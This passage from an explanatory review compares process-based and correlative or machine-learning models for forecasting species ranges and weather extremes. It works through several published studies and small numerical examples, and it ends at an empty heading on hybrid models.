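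MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, starts by assuming that a species is equally likely to be anywhere in the study region. It then shifts that distribution just far enough that its average conditions match those at the recorded sites. To capture curved responses, it derives extra variables from each input, such as its square, its product with another input, or a "hinge" that stays flat up to some value and then rises. A penalty called regularisation limits how many of these variables it uses. With enough of them, MaxEnt can fit almost any boundary in the data, including one that exists only because a desert or an ocean stopped the species from spreading.

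TTR-SDM is much more constrained. Its name refers to the transport of resources within a plant, because a plant needs both carbon from its leaves and nitrogen from its roots. Besides the rules for carbon gain, the model has rules for how nitrogen uptake depends on soil moisture, soil nitrogen and soil temperature, and for how temperature affects growth and respiration. It simulates growth at each place month by month, so cold can limit growth in winter and drought can limit it in summer. Once the plant's biomass settles at a steady value, the model converts that value into a probability that the species is present. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to the Australian records by inverse calibration.

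The researchers also tried a version of the model with fewer free parameters. The standard version has 29, eight of which describe how photosynthesis responds to its surroundings. They replaced these eight with the Farquhar model, a standard set of equations for photosynthesis in a leaf, and used the same constants for every species, which left 21 parameters to fit.

| Model | Mean AUC, Australian data | Mean AUC abroad, 46 species | Records of *Acacia saligna* found abroad, of 322 |
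|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.986 | 0.61 | 69 |
| TTR-SDM, standard | 0.965 | 0.72 | 219 |
| TTR-SDM with Farquhar photosynthesis | 0.964 | 0.75 | 262 |

MaxEnt was slightly ahead on the Australian data used for fitting, but the ranking reversed abroad. There MaxEnt was well behind, and for a quarter of the species its AUC was 0.52 or lower, which is hardly better than guessing. Choosing a model by its score on the Australian data would have meant choosing the worst one for predicting abroad.

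*Acacia saligna*, a wattle from Western Australia, illustrates the averages. MaxEnt predicted its presence in South Africa's Western Cape but missed it in Ethiopia, Mexico, California, Spain and Portugal. Both versions of TTR-SDM marked all of these regions as suitable. Sensitivity and the counts in the last column ignore false alarms, which favours TTR-SDM because it marks more land as suitable. The AUC figures account for false alarms and give the same ranking.

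MaxEnt marked too little land abroad as suitable for all 46 species. The standard version of TTR-SDM did so for 43 species and the Farquhar version for 39, but usually by a smaller margin. For officials screening potentially invasive plants, marking too little land is more dangerous than marking too much.

As in the pollen study, the gap between the models depended on how novel the conditions were. Higgins and colleagues scored each location abroad for dissimilarity, with values above 1 indicating conditions outside the Australian data. The three models were about equally likely to identify a real occurrence where the score was below 1. As the score rose above 1, that probability fell fastest for MaxEnt and slowest for the Farquhar version. Two studies with different organisms, regions, models and measures of dissimilarity found the same pattern, which is better evidence than either result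 alone.

### Was the Australian contest fair?

Higgins and colleagues gave all the models the same climate and soil data and the same records, so extra information can't explain why TTR-SDM won. But they used the inputs that TTR-SDM requires, which they acknowledge favoured it. They also ran MaxEnt on its default settings. A stronger penalty on complexity might have made MaxEnt fit Australia less closely and predict better elsewhere.

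The choice of background points, which the models treat as absences, may have hurt MaxEnt too. The study used about as many background points as presences, and half of the species had 98 or fewer presences. MaxEnt users normally take far more, and the pollen study took 50,000. Half of the points also came from outside Australia, to cover climates that Australia lacks. Some of these were probably in places where the species could have grown if planted. A flexible model can wrongly learn from such points that foreign climates are unsuitable. A model that must explain every absence through plant growth is less prone to this mistake. That is a real advantage, but better background points would reduce this advantage.

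No model did well in absolute terms. The best had an AUC of 0.75 abroad, so in a quarter of all pairs of one presence and one absence, it ranked the absence higher. The test data may explain some of these errors, because many of the species are still spreading and land managers in some countries control them, so a location without the plant may still be suitable. Plants on a new continent also meet new competitors and diseases. TTR-SDM has no equations for these, but its parameters come from the plant's Australian range, so they already reflect the effects of other species there.

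A process-based model can therefore transfer much better than the most popular correlative program as many people use it, but the contest doesn't show how a carefully tuned correlative model would have compared. Smaller studies of introduced plants have found no clear winner.

### A flounder's range over a decade

Both of these tests concern where a species could live once its range has stabilized. A fisheries manager needs to know where the fish will be in the next few years, which depends partly on where they are now. Fredston, Ovando and colleagues (2026) tested a process-based model on this shorter timescale in *Dynamic range models improve the near-term forecast for a marine species*. They studied summer flounder, a heavily fished flatfish of the US east coast, fitting the model to survey catches from 1972 to 2006 and testing it on catches from 2007 to 2016.

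A dynamic range model simulates a population that is spread over several places. Here there were ten patches, each covering one degree of latitude between North Carolina and the Canadian border. Every year, young fish join each patch, fish of all ages die or survive, and some adults move to a neighbouring patch. The share that survives is

s = e^−(f + m)

where f is the death rate from fishing and m the natural death rate. If f is 0.5 and m is 0.25, then e^−0.75, or about 47%, survive the year. The researchers took fishing rates from the official stock assessment and an approximate natural death rate from the same source. They estimated most of the remaining parameters from the survey, as in inverse calibration.

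Nobody knew which part of the flounder's life responds most to temperature, so they built four versions. One had no temperature effect at all. In the other three, temperature affected either recruitment (the arrival of young fish), mortality or the movement of adults. The effect works through a bell-shaped index

I = e^(−½((T − τ)/ω)²)

where T is the temperature at the sea floor, τ the best temperature and ω the width of the bell. For recruitment, the survey data put τ at about 14.8 °C and ω at about 1.5 °C. At 17.8 °C the index is e^−2, so a patch receives only about 14% of the young fish it would get at the best temperature.

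Fredston and colleagues compared the four versions with two simpler forecasts. The first was a generalised additive model, a correlative model that predicted catches from bottom temperature alone, and the second was a persistence forecast, in which the fish stay where they were in 2006. They compared all six by how well they predicted the centre of the range and its warm southern and cold northern edges.

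The recruitment version, the mortality version and the persistence forecast did best overall. The recruitment and mortality versions clearly beat persistence at the warm edge, which persistence placed too far north. In every year, the observed centre and both edges fell within the recruitment version's 95% interval. The correlative model spread the flounder over too much of the coast, with the warm edge too far south and the cold edge much too far north. But the movement version and the version without a temperature effect also did poorly, even though they are just as process-based as the recruitment and mortality versions.

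This was a weaker test of extrapolation than the other two. The flounder's main move north, of about 155 kilometres, happened between 1990 and 2002, within the fitting period. The range hardly shifted during the test decade, which is why a forecast of no change did so well. The models also received the temperatures that ships measured in those years, whereas a forecaster in 2006 would have had to predict them. The correlative model was a basic one that Fredston and colleagues did not try to refine.

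Unlike the best forecasts, the correlative model also ignores where the fish were the year before. It looks only at the current temperature, so it can place fish in a northern patch that is warm enough but that no fish have reached, which may explain some of its errors. The dynamic range models carry each year's fish over into the next, and the persistence forecast does only that. A correlative model could include last year's catch as an input without containing any biology.

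### Mechanism or rigidity?

Even if a process-based model predicted better in a fair comparison, the reason would be uncertain. Specifying how a plant grows rules out many response curves. TTR-SDM, for example, cannot fit a curve in which a species thrives at 12 and 16 °C but not at 14, even if the records suggest one. Such a model may extrapolate better because its curves are true, because they are simple and so less likely to fit noise in the data, or both.

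A simple model can extrapolate better than a flexible one without containing any biology, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tree's true growth equals the temperature, and four sites at 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees have measured growth of 4, 6.5, 7.5 and 10 because of small measurement errors. A cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, but at 14 degrees, where true growth is 14, it predicts 31.5. The best straight line misses every point slightly but predicts 13.65, because it cannot bend to fit the errors.

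Higgins and colleagues offer both explanations. They suggest that their physiological rules are universal and so hold abroad, and also that the rules make the model more rigid and so less likely to overfit. Their Farquhar version predicted better still, but it contained more physiology and also had eight fewer parameters to fit, so the gain from 0.72 to 0.75 could come from either change.

The fitted process-based models in the pollen study get closer to an answer. They were fitted to the same species ranges as the correlative models, so independent measurements cannot explain their advantage. Rigidity still could, if the fitted models can produce fewer different maps as their parameters vary. Counting parameters does not show how rigid a model is. CASTANEA has about 80 parameters and a plain logistic regression on six inputs has seven, but nobody can tell from CASTANEA's equations how many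 different maps it can produce.

In the pollen study, the process-based models also had more information than the correlative ones. They ran on daily weather, while the correlative models ran on four climate summaries. A late frost after a warm spell appears in the daily series but not in the minimum temperature of the coldest month. The researchers also set CASTANEA's threshold for the presence of a species using the lower carbon dioxide level of the early Holocene, the warm period that followed the ice age, and the correlative models had no input for carbon dioxide. Knowing which details matter is arguably what a mechanistic model contributes, but a modeller could also give such details to a correlative model, for instance as a count of frosts after the buds open.

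The flounder models are the best evidence that rigidity is not the whole explanation. All four versions had the same age structure and the same patches, and the one without a temperature effect was the most rigid, yet its predictions were among the worst. A constrained model also needs the right processes, which in this case meant that temperature affected the birth or death of fish rather than the movement of adults.

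But the version that forecasts best may not be the one that best describes the biology, as Fredston and colleagues accept. The recruitment version explains the flounder's distribution by where young fish appear and the mortality version by where fish survive, yet both forecast well. Fredston and colleagues also identified the best forecasters using the test decade itself. Someone forecasting in 2006 would have had to choose among the four versions without those results, although the recruitment and mortality versions already best matched the spread of fish along the coast in the earlier data.

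Some of the same researchers describe dynamic range models in a way that makes the two explanations hard to separate. In the paper on their software package *drmr*, da Cunha Godoy, Fredston and colleagues (2026) write that the model's assumptions amount to "a biologically informed non-linear function of the environmental variables". On this view, a dynamic range model is a statistical model of catches, and its forecasts improve because it must obey certain biological facts. For instance, two-year-old fish must be the survivors of last year's one-year-olds.

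The distinction still matters in practice. If the advantage comes mainly from simple curves, modellers could get much of it with little effort by forcing correlative models to use smooth responses with a single peak. That would suit the many species whose physiology nobody has measured. But the benefit would be fragile, because a rigid curve with the wrong shape fails badly in new conditions and modellers can't detect the error in the old data, as with the growth equation without a heat term. If the advantage comes mainly from true mechanisms, foresters should expect it to last into stranger climates, and greenhouse experiments would be worth funding.

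To tell whether the advantage comes from constraint or from correct mechanisms, researchers would need to compare a process-based model with a correlative one that has the same inputs and equally restricted curves. They could also run a process-based model with deliberately wrong equations and see how much of the advantage remains. None of the three studies did either. On the evidence so far, the most plausible view is that constraint explains a good part of the advantage, and that the constraints have to be roughly true to help.

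*A protocol for the biodiversity model intercomparison project* (Velazco, Briscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, planned comparison of 13 kinds of model, using common data for 72 species. Three kinds are correlative and seven are process-based, including dynamic range models. The species include North American birds, Finnish plants, European freshwater invertebrates, and Australian tropical vertebrates, which will extend the evidence beyond well-studied trees and a single commercial fish.

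The remaining three are simple baselines. One repeats the average of the last ten years at each location, another extends each location's trend in a straight line, and the third fills in values from nearby locations. They will test whether elaborate models predict better than simple rules, as the persistence forecast did for the flounder. They will not show whether including mechanism improves prediction, because none of them responds to climate, and a process-based model could beat all three just by having a sensible temperature curve. The comparison between process-based and correlative models will also be hard to interpret, because six of the seven process-based approaches can be hybrids, and several of these start from a correlative suitability map.

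## When do process-based models fail or do no better?

Process-based models have predicted worse than learned ones when moved from cold sites to much warmer ones, and often no better over short periods in which little changed. It is hard to know how common such results are, because researchers have run few tests that could reveal them. *The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested* (Uribe Rivera, Guillera Arroita and colleagues, 2022) reviewed models that forecast changes in species' ranges. Researchers had compared only nine of 29 types of process-based model with simpler models on data from a later period. Those comparisons covered dispersal, demography and the chance that surveyors overlook a species that is present, but not physiology, which is central to both PHENOFIT and TTR-SDM.

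The review found no comparisons of transferability, meaning how well a model keeps its accuracy in a later period. Suppose one model's AUC falls from 0.90 on its own data to 0.80 forty years later, while another's falls from 0.77 to 0.76. The first model is still more accurate, but it is losing accuracy faster, which matters to a forester planning for 2090. The pollen study has since measured this loss for European trees, but in September 2026 Velazco and colleagues described systematic comparisons across types of model and organism as still limited. The existing studies can therefore show how process-based models fail, but they can't establish how often they do.

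### Cherry blossom in cold and warm Japan

*Rethinking Model Transferability* (Bauer, Schiffers and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such failures. It uses records of first bloom in Japan's cherry trees at 48 sites, with 27 to 64 years of data each. Average September-to-May temperatures at these sites range from 5.1 °C in Sapporo to 15.4 °C in Kagoshima.

Cherry buds need cold before warmth can open them, so a warm winter can delay the blossom, even though a warm spring brings it forward. The process-based model, PhenoFlex, adds up cold hour by hour until the buds have had enough, then gradually switches to adding up warmth until they open. The researchers fitted its 12 parameters to the bloom dates. They compared it with a Gaussian process, a machine-learning method that fits a smooth relation between temperature and bloom date and relies most on recorded seasons similar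 to the one being predicted. They fitted both methods at each of 48 sites and applied every fitted model at all 48, which gave 2,304 pairs of fitting and prediction sites per method. They counted a root mean square error below 5 days as acceptable.

Bauer and colleagues define a model's validity domain as the pairs of fitting-site and new-site temperatures for which the error stays below the limit. Ecologists already used the term forecast horizon for how far a model can move from its data before its predictions become unreliable. A validity domain also depends on where the model starts. A move of three degrees may be safe from 7 to 10 °C but unsafe from 12 to 15 °C. A dissimilarity index could give both moves the same score because it measures only the distance.

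The process-based model transferred well among sites between about 6 and 12 °C, where its error grew only slightly with distance. Between 12 and 15 °C its validity domain narrowed. Above 15 °C its error exceeded 5 days even when the fitting site was very similar. The Gaussian process had a narrower but more even validity domain. At sites much like its own, its error stayed below 5 days but was larger than the process-based model's. Large moves gave a mixed result:

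| Fitted at | Applied at | Process-based error | Gaussian process error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold sites | Warm sites | Over 20 days, with many failed predictions | About 12 to 15 days |
| Warm sites | Cold sites | About 15 days | Over 20 days |

The learned model clearly did better from cold to warm, which is the direction of climate change. But an error of 12 days is too large for anyone who needs the date to within 5 days, so both models failed. The largest of these moves, from Sapporo to Kagoshima, is also a jump of ten degrees.

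Two scoring choices affect the comparison. In some years the process-based model gave no bloom date, often when Bauer and colleagues had moved it from a cold site to a temperate or warm one. They scored each of these failures as an error of 35 days, which they call arbitrary. They also used root mean square error, which a few such failures can dominate. If a model is 5 days off in three years out of four and fails in the fourth, its score is the square root of 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 1,225, or about 18 days. With a penalty of 20 days, it would be about 11. The cold-to-warm ranking may therefore depend on the size of the penalty, and on whether a missing date should count as worse than a date that is two weeks wrong.

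They also set the learned model's error at its own site to zero, assuming that a Gaussian process fits a dataset of this size almost perfectly, but kept the process-based model's measured error. A perfect fit to past blooms doesn't mean that a model will predict next year's, so these zeros are no reason to prefer the learned model at its home site. The zeros may also have slightly widened the learned model's validity domain, because the researchers interpolated between tested pairs, although they took a step to limit this effect.

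### Why the cherry model broke down in the warmth

Bauer and colleagues suspect that the failed predictions come from the part of the model that adds up cold. In warm places the bloom date depends more on how much cold the buds have had, which nobody can observe directly. As an invented example, suppose a model is fitted in Sapporo, where winters always supply at least 80 units of cold. Hardly any warmth accumulates there in midwinter, so the bloom date is about the same whether dormancy ends in December or February. A requirement of 30 units then fits the records about as well as one of 70. In a warm city that gets 50 units, a model that requires 30 predicts a bloom date, but one that requires 70 predicts none. Many of the failed predictions probably arose this way.

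This explanation is incomplete, because data from warm sites did not solve the problem. When Bauer and colleagues fitted the model to all the sites together, it performed strongly under most conditions but still lost accuracy in warm ones. They conclude that the equations omit something. Dormancy may not follow the model's two stages in a warm winter. The tree is also close to its climatic limit, and south of Kagoshima a more heat-adapted cherry largely replaces it.

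The researchers estimated errors under future warming by testing the models on past seasons as warm as those that climate models project. They expect errors of 4 to 5 days by 2050 at the coldest sites, from Sapporo to Aomori, under a moderate scenario, and up to 15 days at the warmer sites, from Kanazawa to Nagasaki, even under the most optimistic one. If other trees behave similarly, a forester in the Alps could rely on such a model for longer than one on the Mediterranean coast. Bauer and colleagues advise modellers to combine records from contrasting climates, which helps more than adding records from similar ones.

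### Birds over 40 years and 14 years

Adding a process to a model can also fail to improve its predictions. In *How complex should models be?*, Fordham, Bertelsmeier and colleagues (2018) fitted models of 20 British breeding birds to data from around 1970 and tested them on data from around 2010. The simpler models were correlative, while the more complex hybrids also simulated populations and the dispersal of birds between them.

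The hybrids tended to predict where ranges would shift more accurately than the correlative models did, but only when the researchers left out land use. Adding land-use data from a single point in time, alongside the changing climate, improved the correlative models' forecasts. One possible explanation is that errors in the land-use map spread through a hybrid's simulation. If the map shows a valley as bare farmland and trees have since grown there, a correlative model may get the valley wrong. A hybrid may also get every place wrong that woodland birds could reach only through the valley.

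The correlative models predicted how much each range would grow or shrink as well as the hybrids did, or better. The extra processes would not have helped a conservation official identify which species will lose the most range.

The Swiss breeding bird survey allowed a broader test over a shorter period. Briscoe, Zurell and colleagues (2021), in *Can dynamic occupancy models improve predictions of species' range dynamics?*, studied 69 species at 267 sites, each one square kilometre, from 2000 to 2013. They fitted models to the first three, five or ten years and tested them on the rest. The process-based candidates were dynamic occupancy models, which describe how a species gains and loses sites:

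p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c

Here p is the probability that a site is occupied this year, and p′ is the same probability for next year. The chance that the species disappears from an occupied site is e, and the chance that it colonises an empty one is c. If p is 0.5, e is 0.2 and c is 0.1, occupancy falls to 0.45 next year and about 0.42 the year after. It keeps falling towards 0.33 even if the environment stays the same, whereas a correlative model would predict no change. Radchuk and her co-authors would call e and c imposed rather than emergent, because the researchers estimated them from the survey.

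The best model depended on what was being predicted. Boosted regression trees, a correlative method, produced the most accurate maps for 84 to 97% of the species, depending on the data used for fitting. The dynamic models were better at predicting whether a species was increasing or declining, provided they had ten years of data. Briscoe and colleagues scored these trend predictions by the chance that a model puts two years in the right order. The correlative and other static models averaged 0.49, about the same as guessing.

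No method did well at the sites that gained or lost a species during the study. At those sites, the boosted trees had a mean AUC of 0.69 to 0.73 and the other methods 0.64 to 0.68, compared with more than 0.8 across all sites. The high overall scores came largely from sites that neither gained nor lost a species, where a forecast of change is least useful.

The boosted trees could also use 14 environmental variables, while computing time limited the other methods to four. With four variables, a dynamic model that also accounts for birds that surveys missed has 12,288 candidate versions, and fitting them took 2 to 14 days for one species and one set of years. Fitting the boosted trees for every species and set of years took less than five hours in total. When Briscoe and colleagues limited the boosted trees to the same four variables, most of the gap seems to have closed, though the trees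 stayed slightly ahead on average. This suggests that the trees produced better maps mainly because they used the extra variables.

Adding a process to a model can only help if the process has a noticeable effect on the data. Allowing for missed birds made little difference in most cases, because Swiss surveyors rarely miss one. A single visit has a 77% chance of detecting a typical species if it is present, so three visits miss it 0.23³, or about 1%, of the time. The sparrowhawk is harder to find, with a 46% chance per visit, so three visits miss it about 16% of the time. Estimates of its occupied area differed by as much as 85% between models with and without the correction.

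The test conditions were also similar to those in the fitting data. Some values fell outside that data, especially when the models were fitted to only three years of it, but the models rarely used those variables. The test therefore covers the kind of conditions in which correlative models do well anyway.

### Simulated plants with known biology

With real birds, nobody knows all the processes at work. Zurell, Thuiller and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting species range dynamics*, avoided this problem by simulating a plant community, individual by individual, and sampling data from it as a field team might. They then changed the climate and compared five kinds of model, ranging from a purely correlative one, through correlative maps with dispersal or population dynamics added, to a dynamic range model fitted in a single step.

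Every model that included some dynamics predicted substantially better in the changed climate than the purely correlative one. This is evidence for including processes, although the simulated plants reproduced and dispersed by design, which gave models with those processes an advantage. But none of the dynamic models was clearly the best. When the simulated plants had more complex demography and interacted with other species, the simple hybrids that added only dispersal to a correlative map were often the most reliable.

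A model that includes more processes can still predict less accurately than a simpler one if it is missing a process. Calibration can shift the resulting error into other parameters, such as birth and death rates, as with the forest model's rigid growth equation. A correlative map can also be missing a process, but it has fewer parts that the omission can distort.

### Can a flexible method beat the true model?

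The process-based models in all of these tests may have had incorrect or incomplete equations. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) tested whether correct equations would guarantee a better forecast. They generated noisy data from known population models and fitted the same models to those data with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that samples many parameter values and favours those that fit well. The best-fitting values were often far from the true ones, and the forecasts were poor. A method with no population equations made the best short-term forecasts.

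That method, state-space reconstruction, predicts by finding similar stretches in the past record. Suppose the last three counts of a population are 40, 70 and 30, and the record contains a stretch of 42, 68 and 31. If the next count that time was 55, the method predicts about 55 now. In practice it combines several such matches. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that Sugihara's team had used it on a real population, predicting the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method did. One season is not much evidence, but salmon runs are notoriously hard to predict.

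Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, replied that the fault lay in the fitting method. They reran the simplest of the four population models, the logistic map:

N′ = rN(1 − N/K)

In the population model N′ = rN(1 − N/K), N is this year's population, N′ is next year's, r is the growth rate and K is a limit set by the environment. With r = 3.7 and K = 1, the population is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. Two populations that start at 0.30 and 0.31 are at 0.47 and 0.39 after four years, and at 0.74 and 0.40 after eight.

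After enough years, a run of the true model is unrelated to the observed series, although both fluctuate by the same amount. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28. Predicting the average every year gives errors with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Fitting the whole series at once therefore favours growth rates that keep the population stable, and attributes the real fluctuations to counting errors.

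Hartig and Dormann cut the 50-year series into short pieces and gave each its own unknown starting value, so that the simulated and observed populations had no time to drift apart. The estimates of r became almost unbiased, and the model's short-term errors were lower than those Perretti and colleagues reported for the model-free methods. Hartig and Dormann did not rerun those methods, and they tested only the logistic map. They expect the same solution to work for the other three models, which is plausible because the same drift affects any chaotic model.

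Perretti and his collaborators also made an argument that better fitting cannot answer. Real dynamics differ from any model of them, so a contest that includes the correct equations could only take place in a simulation. They called this "the true model myth". *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* accepts that both problems are real but still recommends equations. It argues that a modeller can check whether a fitted model is likely to forecast badly and, if the model passes, generate artificial data from it to estimate how uncertain its forecasts are. It considers the reliability of model-free forecasts unknown. That seems too strong, since a forecaster can hold back the last ten years of data and score any method on them, although this tests the method only under familiar conditions.

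A compromise is to use both approaches in one model. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) combined known equations with nonparametric parts, which made short-term predictions more accurate when the parameters were very uncertain.

Perretti and colleagues showed that correct equations are not enough for a good forecast if the parameters are wrong. This does not show that flexible methods extrapolate better. State-space reconstruction needs a stretch of the past that resembles the present, and there may not be one for the climate of 2090.

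### Tracing each failure to a cause

Most of these disappointing results have a likely cause, and the causes call for different remedies:

| Result | Most likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry model fails after a move from cold to warm sites | Badly estimated parameters and a missing process | Records from warm sites, and experiments on dormancy in warm winters |
| British bird hybrids lose their advantage when given land use | Wrong inputs | Land-use maps that change over time |
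| Dynamic models draw worse maps of Swiss birds | Too little novelty, and fewer inputs | A test over a longer period with equal inputs |
| Full population models lose to simple hybrids for simulated plants | A missing process | Equations for competition |
| True model of a chaotic population forecasts badly | Badly estimated parameters | Fitting short pieces of the series |

Missing processes, bad parameters and wrong inputs each break one of the four premises behind the case for causal models. A sound process-based model can still do no better when conditions have changed too little, because the old correlations hold and a correlative model can use them safely. The flounder test is another example, since the fish hardly moved during the test decade.

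Some of these diagnoses are firmer than others. Hartig and Dormann changed only the fitting method and the problem went away, which is strong evidence that the method was the cause. The explanation for the British birds is a conjecture. Every kind of model forecast poorly at Swiss sites that gained or lost a species, so those failures have no obvious cause.

The cause of a failure matters because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, adding equations for a missing process means estimating more parameters. Modellers can often tell a missing process from bad parameters by fitting the same equations to data from a wider range of conditions. If the error disappears, the parameters were wrong, but if it remains, as it did for cherries in the warmest parts of Japan, the equations probably need changing.

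## How do physical and learned models compare in weather, rivers and cells?

Learned models now predict ordinary weather better than physical ones, and the best of them handle many locally unprecedented events. But one learned model failed badly on storms stronger than any in its training data. Neural networks have predicted rare floods better than conventional river models. In cell biology, nobody has yet run the comparison that would show what known biological rules add to a model's predictions.

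### Two kinds of weather model

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculates how each box will change over the next few minutes, using equations for moving air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network. Its developers train it on past global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours later from its current state. To forecast further ahead, they feed each output back in as the next input.

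Learned weather models depend partly on physical ones. The usual training record, ERA5, comes from a physical model that meteorologists adjusted to fit observations, so the networks learn in part from that model's output. Most AI models also start their forecasts from a similar analysis.

AI models are ahead in ordinary forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, whose five-day forecasts misplaced the centres of storms in 2023 and 2024 by an average of 230 km. The leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), missed by 370 km. The AI model's three-day wind-speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model.

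Physical models still help predict a storm's strength. US forecasters average several existing models, and at long lead times that average was more accurate than the AI model. Combining the average with the AI model improved on the average alone by about 6%.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Average scores don't show how well a model predicts the rarest storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain none. They took the 1979–2015 training data for FourCastNet, an AI model, and deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. It also removed a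 quarter of the data, so they trained a control version on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms.

They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. The control version predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well but slightly underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

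This failure is unsafe because a forecaster would have received a plausible forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because the two versions were about equally accurate on global weather and weak cyclones.

The network could learn from strong storms in other regions if those storms got their energy in the same way. When the researchers removed strong cyclones in just the Western Pacific or just the North Atlantic from the training data, the network still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics were always in the training data but did not help. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour.

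In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to the models learning from similar storms in other regions, which they call translocation. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

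The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learned about rain in one region to another, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. Besides lacking strong examples, the altered data contained false ones, in which very moist air produced only 30 mm of rain. These would have corrupted even a model that had learned the true relation between moisture and rain. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it deleted samples and left the rest unchanged, but it covers only one AI model and one type of event.

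### Record heat, cold and wind

Local records are a milder test, since a temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, but they provide many more cases. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every value in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many came from neighbouring locations during the same event. They compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast.

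Most of the AI models had smaller average errors than the physical model HRES over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The further an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

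Part of the gap may arise because the models predict different things. Developers usually train this type of AI model to minimise squared error, which makes it predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40 °C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 34 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The average is 35.8 °C, so the AI model predicts no record even if it has learned the odds exactly. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes predict 40 °C and sometimes 34 °C. This produces both correct record forecasts and false alarms.

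Scoring only the days when a record occurred ignores the false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a team that includes the lead author of the earlier study, counted both kinds of error for 2022. Their rates imply these numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records correctly forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
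|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Which model is best depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. HRES is best if only misses count, while the AI models are best at longer lead times under a score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. Biegert and colleagues separated how much information each forecast carried from how well its values were calibrated, and found that the models carried roughly the same amount of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after recalibration, AI models were the most informative in most settings. For a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, though, a missed heatwave is probably worse than a false alarm, so the raw HRES forecast would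 be safer.

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble using the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. On record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble.

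Between 39 and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics ensemble's past errors, reduced its share to between 9 and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The physics ensemble therefore missed so many records in large part because its forecasts were too similar to one another.

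These results are strong, but they cover only temperature in a single year and depend on which data are treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat physics when judged against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the other. They won by a smaller margin when judged against weather stations, which are a more independent check. There, 50 to 52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for physics. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but argue that this does not currently make them worse than physics models at forecasting record heat.

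Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble forecast cyclone locations better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately. AI models may also be weak on unusual paths. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather beat physics models on cyclone tracks overall but not on rare tracks with a sudden turn.

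The weak winds seem to come largely from the training data. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network trained on it learns to predict winds that are too weak. Alet and colleagues also trained their model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, and its wind forecasts beat those of the specialised physics model without any added equations.

### Hybrids in a warmer climate

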